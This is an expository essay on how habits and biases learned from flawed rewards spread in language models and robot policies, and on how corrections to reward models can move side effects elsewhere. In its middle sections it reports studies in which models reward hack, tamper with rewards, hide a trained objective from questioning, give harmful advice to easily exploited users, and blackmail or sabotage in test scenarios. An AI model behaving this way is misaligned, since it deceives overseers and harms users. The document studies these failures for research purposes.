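A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. A language model gives every possible next word a number and converts these numbers into probabilities. If training adds 1.4 to the number for "goblin" in every context, the odds of the word become about four times as high everywhere. A rate of 1 in 100 rises to about 4 in 100, and 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000. Most of the extra uses of the word would still appear under the Nerdy prompt, even though its odds had risen by the same factor under every other prompt. OpenAI does not offer this explanation, and the real mechanism may be more complicated.

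Training on the model's own outputs could spread the habit further. Playful answers earn more reward, and some of them mention creatures, so the policy learns to mention creatures more often. OpenAI then uses some of the policy's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and this strengthens the habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

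OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

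As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex never to talk about these creatures, or any other animals, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). An instruction like this suppresses the habit without undoing the training that produced it. Anyone testing for the habit should therefore run Codex without the instruction, using the command OpenAI published for this.

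### What the goblin evidence leaves open

The parallel rise during training suggests that the habit spread directly from the rewarded condition to the unrewarded one. The habit also survived in GPT-5.5, which suggests that reused outputs mattered too. OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, or one with the reward but without the reused outputs, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Some other part of the training may also have favoured creatures.

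The audit also can't show that the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the answer again would help separate the two explanations. The difference matters for the repair, because a model that is still rewarded for playfulness may switch to another whimsical word. OpenAI also doesn't explain why playful answers mentioned goblins so often to begin with.

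### A procedure for finding spread

OpenAI's investigation can serve as a general procedure. Suppose one policy controls a robot hand in many tasks but receives a human-likeness reward only in the throwing tasks. The team suspects that the hand has started to hold its little finger out.

1. Measure how often the finger sticks out at several points in training, in throwing tasks and in tasks without the reward. Do the same for a copy of the policy that trains for equally long without the human-likeness reward.
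2. Collect attempts at the same throw, some with the finger out and some without, and check which part of the reward favours the first group. Then use edits to test whether the finger itself changes the score.
3. Search any recordings of the policy that the team has reused, whether as demonstrations or in preference pairs.
4. Keep measuring in later versions, including those that never trained on the suspect reward, and switch off any rule that would hide the habit.

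The main thing missing from OpenAI's account is the copy in the first step. Without that copy, a habit that appears in every task could come from the ordinary task reward.

Detecting a rare habit takes a large sample. If the rate of a habit doubles between two versions, about two thirds of all mentions in equal samples will come from the newer one. Detecting a two-to-one split takes about 68 mentions, by the formula for preference trials in the previous section, or roughly 23 from the old version and 45 from the new. That requires about 2,300 responses from each version if the old rate was 1 in 100, and about 230,000 if it was 1 in 10,000. A company with ChatGPT's traffic can easily collect that many, but a robotics laboratory can detect only fairly common habits.

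The procedure also works only if somebody already suspects a particular habit. OpenAI checked for goblins because a researcher happened to notice them. A team could instead count every word in the output of the old and new versions and list those that have become much more common. With 50,000 words and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about 2,500 would look suspicious by chance, so the team would need a far stricter threshold and a second sample to confirm the results. For a robot hand, there are fewer things to measure, such as how long each joint stays near each angle.

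### When a model's own outputs become preference data

Reusing outputs can strengthen a habit as well as preserve it. A developer might sample two answers to each prompt, keep the better one, and train the next version to imitate it. If answers with a certain tic are as good as the others, the tic should stay about as common as it was. But if an answer with the tic beats one without it 60% of the time, a tic that appears in a fraction q of answers will appear in 1.2q − 0.2q² of the next version's answers. Starting from 1%, it reaches about 6% after ten rounds. This can happen even if nobody likes the tic, as long as it tends to accompany something people do like.

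Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained such a link into a language model with 7 billion parameters. When a prompt contained "can you", about half of the model's answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. They then sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and made preference pairs from the best and worst. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. People who labelled answers in the same way produced a similar split, 36% to 1%.

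When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings nevertheless scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

The habit also spread well beyond prompts with the phrase "can you". Before this training, the model mentioned AI in 42% of its answers to prompts with the phrase and in 12% of the others. The overall starting rate was 19%, which suggests that only about a quarter of the test prompts contained the phrase. However, the reward model presumably scored answers to both kinds of prompt during training, so its mistaken rule could have spread the habit to prompts without the phrase. The Nerdy reward never scored answers without the Nerdy prompt, so that case needs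 a different explanation. A team that finds a habit in a new place should check whether any reward was active there before concluding that the policy spread the habit by itself.

How much the habit grew depended heavily on the link between "AI" and answer quality. Picking the best of 16 answers did not make the word more common when answers with and without it were equally good, but raised its frequency from 11% to 33% when answers with it were only slightly better. Hahm and colleagues also used the biased preference data to train two models that had no such link of their own. The share of answers with "AI" rose much less, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. In another test, ordinary preference data amplified the habit once 5% of the pairs had "AI" in only the preferred answer.

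Collecting new comparisons after each round of training was slow to help. Amplification continued for three rounds, weakened in the fourth and was much smaller in the fifth. By then, nearly all the new answers mentioned AI, so few of the new pairs favoured the word. Quality also improved more slowly.

Ding and colleagues' four rounds of comparisons could miss a habit in a similar way. If every tuned policy holds the hand's little finger out, labellers never see a pair in which only one hand does so, and they can't penalise the habit.

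Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between the word and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter. The goblins may be an example from ordinary training, if the Nerdy reward favoured playfulness and creatures were rewarded only because they appeared in playful answers.

### From some of a reward's flaws to others

In the examples so far, the same habit has appeared in more situations. A policy that learns to exploit some errors in a flawed reward might also begin to exploit others. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by training a model to score highly with a biased reward model and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the trained model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in *Open Source Replication of the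 Auditing Game Model Organism*.

They first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. They then sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the relevant biases each answer exploited, and used DPO to favour the answers with the highest counts. They held out five biases from this stage and removed the examples in which those five could apply. In tests with 100 prompts per bias, the model then exploited both the five held-out biases and the others more often than before.

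This is controlled evidence that the habit spread, but the model had already read about the held-out biases. It learned to act on what it knew about reward models in general, which is easier than discovering a new flaw. In a harder test, the model could learn of a bias only from a news article in the prompt. The Llama model followed the preference only slightly more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than to someone else, such as an academic reviewer, and the margins of error largely overlapped. In a version built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

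The training method also changed how far the behaviour spread. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers instead of using DPO, it exploited the practised biases more than before but the held-out ones less. They suggest that their filter missed some examples where the answer could have exploited a held-out bias but did not, so imitation would teach the model not to exploit that bias. DPO instead trains the model on the contrast between a high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one. The low-scoring answers usually exploited no biases, so the contrast could teach the model a general rule to exploit any bias that applies, including the held-out ones.

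The team also found some evidence of a shared mechanism inside the model. One feature of a sparse autoencoder was active on the documents about reward models and also when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or told people to vote. It also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so it may not represent anything as specific as pleasing a reward model.

In the last stage, the team trained the model to hide its objective. Automated questioning had often led earlier versions to describe the biases, but it almost never got the final version to do so. The final version still exploited the biases as often as before, so asking a model about its habits can't replace measuring how often they occur.

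A robot hand that learns only from joint angles and rewards could not acquire this objective in the same way, because its training includes no documents. Language models in everyday use have probably been trained on real research about the biases of reward models, so the experiment is more relevant to them.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Models that learn to exploit flaws in a reward can also start to misbehave in other ways. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, describe two earlier results on reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designer intended. Denison and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy hacks could go on to more serious ones, such as tampering with the reward itself, without being trained on them. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that learning to reward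 hack in production training environments led models to misbehave on safety tests and in realistic tasks where they acted as agents. They also found that several measures helped, including more varied safety training.

These are among the most serious examples of spread, because the later behaviour is worse than what the training rewarded. But as Eshuijs and colleagues point out, both studies used closed models and published limited training details, so others cannot easily reproduce the results or know which models they apply to.

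Eshuijs and colleagues' own experiments show that harmful behaviour can also stay limited to the kind of user who rewarded it. They trained 11 language models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on simulated conversations. Half of the simulated users gave high ratings to answers that pleased them in the short term, even when the advice was harmful. The other half rated answers more sensibly. In one example, a validation-seeking 23-year-old wanted to smoke to stay thin, and a trained model said "go for it". When a cautious new parent asked about smoking and stress, the same model suggested relaxation exercises and a doctor.

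The team measured the gap between the two groups:

gap = average harm score for easily exploited users − average harm score for other users

An overall average can hide this gap. If harmful answers score 6 out of 10 for one user in fifty and 2 for everyone else, the average is only 2.08. A test for spread should therefore compare groups of users as well as conditions the developer set up, such as the Nerdy prompt.

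Larger models had smaller gaps when they played a life coach and received explicit notes about the user's character (a correlation of −0.84 with model size). They had larger gaps when they gave general advice and had to infer the user's character from the writing (0.81), and when they answered political questions (0.72). Changing one feature of the setting at a time showed that this reversal came from the model's role and from how openly the prompt revealed that a user was easy to exploit. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would develop a gap.

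These models confined their behaviour to certain users, while ChatGPT's goblins spread. A likely reason is that these models received feedback from both groups of users. A model that encouraged the cautious parent to smoke would have received a poor rating, so training favoured telling the two groups apart. The Nerdy reward did not score answers outside the Nerdy condition, so it did not discourage goblins there.

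### How far wanted traits travel

Developers would like good habits to spread as easily as the goblin habit did. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Their main tests placed a model in a fictional office where it could reach its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

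Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaves well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did.

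A second dataset worked better. In its conversations, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice, so the model isn't tempted itself and has no tools to misuse. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data reduced misbehaviour in the office scenarios as much as 85 million tokens of the scenarios themselves, and the resulting model did best on the broader audits. The quality of the advice was essential. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

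Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither was about blackmail. In another experiment, the team added tool descriptions to ordinary training conversations about harmful requests. Misbehaviour in the office scenarios then fell faster during training, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because the training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs before its safety training. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

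Other work at Anthropic supports a less hopeful view. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also warns that models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning may no longer reveal why a model behaved differently in a new context. His team is therefore working on ways to trace unwanted behaviour by examining the network's internals.

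The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found their best datasets after trying many versions, and several of their own attempts failed to carry over in the way Lindsey describes. Their successes show that training can generalise widely, but not that it usually does. Training and test are also more alike than they first appear, because the advice conversations and the office scenarios both concern people or AIs who could get what they want by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. The lesson may have carried over because the same reasons apply in both.

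Wanted traits also have to hold in nearly every situation, whereas an unwanted habit becomes a problem when it appears in just a few. For example, ChatGPT's goblins could seem to be everywhere even though most answers didn't mention them. A fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% is strong evidence that something carried over, but a model that blackmails people in 19% of tests is still not safe.

The benefit of varied training is the part of this work that applies most directly to robot hands, which can't learn from an explanation of why people prefer relaxed fingers. A team could tune one copy of a policy for human-likeness on ten versions of a throwing task and another on ten different tasks, with the same amount of training. It could then compare how the two copies carry a full cup or hand over a knife, with no human-likeness reward in either task. If variety helps hands as it seems to help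 language models, the copy trained on different tasks should keep more of the wanted movement and fewer habits that make sense only in a throw.

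## Correcting a side effect and checking that it has not moved

Once a team has traced an unwanted habit to a reward, the simplest fix is to drop that reward, as OpenAI did with the one that favoured creature words. A team can rarely do this with a reward model for human-likeness, because the same scores also teach the behaviour the team wants. Instead, it has to remove only the property of the reward that causes the habit.

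### Four kinds of correction

| Correction | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the data | Balance the pairs so that the longer answer wins half the time | New or discarded comparisons, and a new round of training |
| Penalise the property | Subtract points for every extra word | Somebody has to measure the property and choose the size of the penalty |
| Edit the reward model | Remove the part of its internal representation that tracks length | Contrasting examples and access to the network's internals |
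| Retrain with another method | Make the network separate length from quality | The most computation, and strong assumptions about the data |

Changing the data can overcorrect a side effect. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths questions, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of similar length, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 480 words. Padding should not change how often a reward model ranks the correct answer above the wrong one. The oldest model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a bias towards long answers, favoured shorter answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

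Penalties are easier to apply but can be just as imprecise. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of an open reward model called FsfairX. Accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, but fell from 88% to 82% on easy pairs, where the better answer is also more polished. A subtler method, which estimates the effect of length from the data and subtracts it, raised accuracy on the hard pairs to 80% but lowered it on the easy ones to 60%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the method mostly replaced one set of mistakes with another.

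In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that a training method can separate wanted properties from unwanted ones under certain conditions. If somebody can measure the unwanted property, the method keeps only what is statistically independent of it. If that property is length, the method also discards any part of quality that goes along with length, such as useful detail. If nobody can name the unwanted property, the method compares raters and keeps only what they all care about. This fails if every rater shares the same irrelevant preference. For example, if all five of Ding and colleagues' labellers mistook slowness for naturalness, the method could not detect the mistake from their choices alone.

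### What a linear edit removes

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model directly. They collect examples with and without a property, average the network's internal representation h over each group, and take the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction p. The edit removes the part of h that lies along p:

h(edited) = h − α (p · h) p

At α = 1, it removes that part completely. If the reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of h, with weights w, then

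edited score = old score − α (p · h)(w · p)

So the edit is also a penalty. It uses the network's internal estimate of length, p · h, in place of a word count, and w · p sets the size of the penalty according to how much the reward model rewarded length. If the reward model penalized length, w · p is negative and the edit raises the scores of long answers. This is why the same method could correct both the old reward model and the newer ones.

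This kind of edit worked fairly well on three biases. The edit for length was tested on a set of new maths questions, with 64 answers to each written by a policy. It reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, and the top-scoring answer was correct slightly more often (62.8% against 62.1%). Before the edit for hedging, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. The edit reduced this loss in all five reward models. A third edit reduced a preference for answers in certain positions in a list, but only in three of the five models.

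The three edits together reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. The strength of an edit matters, though. One reward model's preference for confident wording had a correlation of 0.18 with whether the answer was correct. A full-strength edit raised this to 0.39, but an edit one and a half times as strong eliminated the correlation. In another reward model, the full-strength edit lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because it removed useful information along with the bias.

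Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the edit could not reduce this without trade-offs, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also consider the preference for particular language models' styles too closely tied to content for a simple edit to correct.

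### Choosing which edits to make

These edits require somebody to choose the bias in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead selects from prepared edits for each new dataset. The edits cover a list of properties, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. Each edit is as strong as it can be without losing too much accuracy on held-out pairs. For a new set of answers, the software ranks the properties by how closely the original scores follow them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies up to four edits, without any new preference labels.

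Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8, 18 and 7 percentage points, compared with about 4 or 5 for the better of two retraining methods. The 18-point gain was on pairs where style conflicts with the right choice. Accuracy there rose from 33% to 51%, which is still no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models with an edited reward model, which gives stronger evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs. The two models' answers averaged 285 and 291 words, compared with 331 and 318 when trained with the unedited reward model. A more capable language model judged the answers less wordy, less sycophantic, and equal or slightly better in quality.

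Shinoda and colleagues make a smaller edit. They find neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. They then hold each of these neurons at its median value, so that it no longer varies between answers. The edit changes 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model and less than 0.1% in FsfairX. It largely avoided the losses on easy pairs, but it also had less effect. When Shinoda and colleagues trained two language models on the first reward model's choices, the edit made Gemma 2's answers about 2% shorter but Llama 3's slightly longer. With FsfairX, the edit shortened answers by 1% at most.

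In their comparison, both length corrections shortened Gemma 2's answers with the first reward model, but exclamation marks rose from 0.50 per answer to 0.66 with the penalty and 0.62 with the subtler method. Exclamation marks did not rise with FsfairX, so this may be a quirk of one reward model. It may also be a sign that a correction can move a side effect, here from length to exclamation marks, instead of removing it.

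### Shorter answers, more confidence, more mistakes

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested for this directly. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the scores of a leading reward model, minus a penalty for length:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and did four training runs at each value. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%.

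With the penalty, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether it was right. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence about 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with it. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused these effects. The model's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

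Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes words, and that reward models already give confident answers higher scores. Once longer answers no longer raise the reward, training optimises more strongly for confidence. The experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism. Shorter answers may have less room for doubts and for working things out, whatever the reward model favours. Training with the length penalty alone would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction successful.

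### What can happen after a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted property changed other than the one the correction targeted.

| True quality | No other unwanted property changes | Another one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
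| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty belongs in the bottom-right corner. Contaminated success is the easiest to mistake for real success because quality does improve, so nobody has a reason to look further.

Overcorrection has two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version will beat the original reward. Or the property being corrected for may carry real information about quality, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer, so no correction strength will improve on the original reward. Plotting quality against several correction strengths distinguishes the two.

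A correction's effects can also depend on the data used to design it. A length correction based on human choices may have different side effects from one based on a language model's choices, even if each removes the link with length in its own data.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection can all give the same results on a fixed set of test examples. This holds for any score calculated from those examples, even if the testers know the true quality of each one.

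The proof uses four cases. In each, every answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, all scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The original reward adds up all three, the corrected reward leaves out length, and the true reward is quality alone. In the test examples, the three properties are unrelated. The examples, the original reward and the corrected reward are the same in all four cases, so every test result is the same too.

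Only the starting policy differs. A policy under a KL penalty cannot easily change one property by itself, because properties that go together in its answers tend to move together. When the correction stops rewarding length, every other property shifts by

change = −(correlation with length in the starting policy's answers) / β

The table gives the results for β = 1. The sign of one correlation is reversed from the published proof so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.

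| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third case, the starting policy's confident answers tend to be short and its good answers tend to be slightly long. The old reward for length therefore lowered confidence and raised quality, and the correction ends both effects. No one could have predicted this from the test examples, because they don't contain those correlations.

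The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the test examples differ from the starting policy's own answers. With a large sample of the policy's answers and a known β, a team could estimate the result before training by giving more weight to the answers that training will favour. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

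Ranking tests also miss changes in the scale of the scores. A correction that halves every gap between scores leaves the rankings unchanged but doubles the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction.

### Testing what the policy does

To check whether the side effect has moved, the team optimises against both the original and the corrected reward, then compares the two sets of outputs for true quality and for every other property it suspects may have been affected. A short training run is enough, as is best-of-n selection, which needs no training. Because the starting policy can determine the result, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two starting policies with different origins.

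They prove that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome, which is almost true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by the same quantities. The measurements are hard to obtain. Measuring true quality requires a judge that does not share the reward model's faults. The list of unwanted properties is never complete, so finding no change supports only the claim that nothing on the list moved. Averages can also hide a change, for example if half the answers become more confident and the other half less confident.

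These findings suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in language models. These properties are connected in ways that are hard to guess. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This suggests that a length penalty might encourage sycophancy, but the training experiment found no significant increase. A correlation like this is a good reason to measure a property during training, but it doesn't reliably predict how the property will change.

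Published corrections can give very different results under this kind of test. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined the subtler length correction that Shinoda and colleagues had used, applying it to five reward models. Across all prompts together, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's answers are scored against other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores on a general test, and three of those had a stronger length bias than before. When the reward models picked the best of many answers, quality on that test rose for two and fell for two. With Fein and colleagues' edit, it rose for four and fell for one.

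Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the new tests. Another 12 reported better results from the policy's own outputs, but not whether other unwanted properties had changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 had enough evidence to certify a success, and none measured confidence in the policy's outputs.

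The corrections may still have worked, and some probably did. Liu and colleagues' policy training comes closer to the standard because it covers quality, wordiness and sycophancy. But its main results leave out stated confidence and factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty.

### Untwisting a robot hand's fingers

Imagine that a robotics team reuses a human-likeness reward and finds that the hand crosses its fingers after a throw. The team subtracts points whenever the fingers cross. It trains two copies of each saved policy for the same length of time, one with the penalty and one without. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

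| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Time with fingers crossed | 12% | 2% |
| Average finger speed, relative | 100 | 70 |
| Peak grip force | 5 newtons | 9 newtons |
| Success with the ball used in training | 70% | 71% |
| Success with an egg | 65% | 48% |

The fingers no longer cross, but only because the hand now moves slowly and squeezes whatever it holds. This is no better or worse than crossing the fingers when the hand holds the ball, but it is harmful when the hand holds the egg. Neither rescoring old recordings nor testing with the ball would have revealed the problem. A reward model like Ding and colleagues', which receives no information about force, could not have penalised the tighter grip directly.

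The team should next try weaker penalties. If half the penalty still keeps the fingers apart and success with the egg recovers, the first penalty was too strong. If every penalty strong enough to keep the fingers apart also breaks eggs, crossing the fingers may sometimes help the hand, as people cross theirs when they turn a pen. The team could then apply the penalty only after the object has left the hand.

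Given the variation that Ding and colleagues reported, confirming the fall from 65% to 48% would take about 70 unrelated policies in each group. Paired copies like these would require fewer.

A simulator can record the speed of every joint and the force of every contact, so the team can check many properties with little extra effort. Some changes, such as a hand that starts to look tense, will still not show up in these measurements. To catch those, the team needs people to watch the two copies side by side and describe in their own words what looks different.
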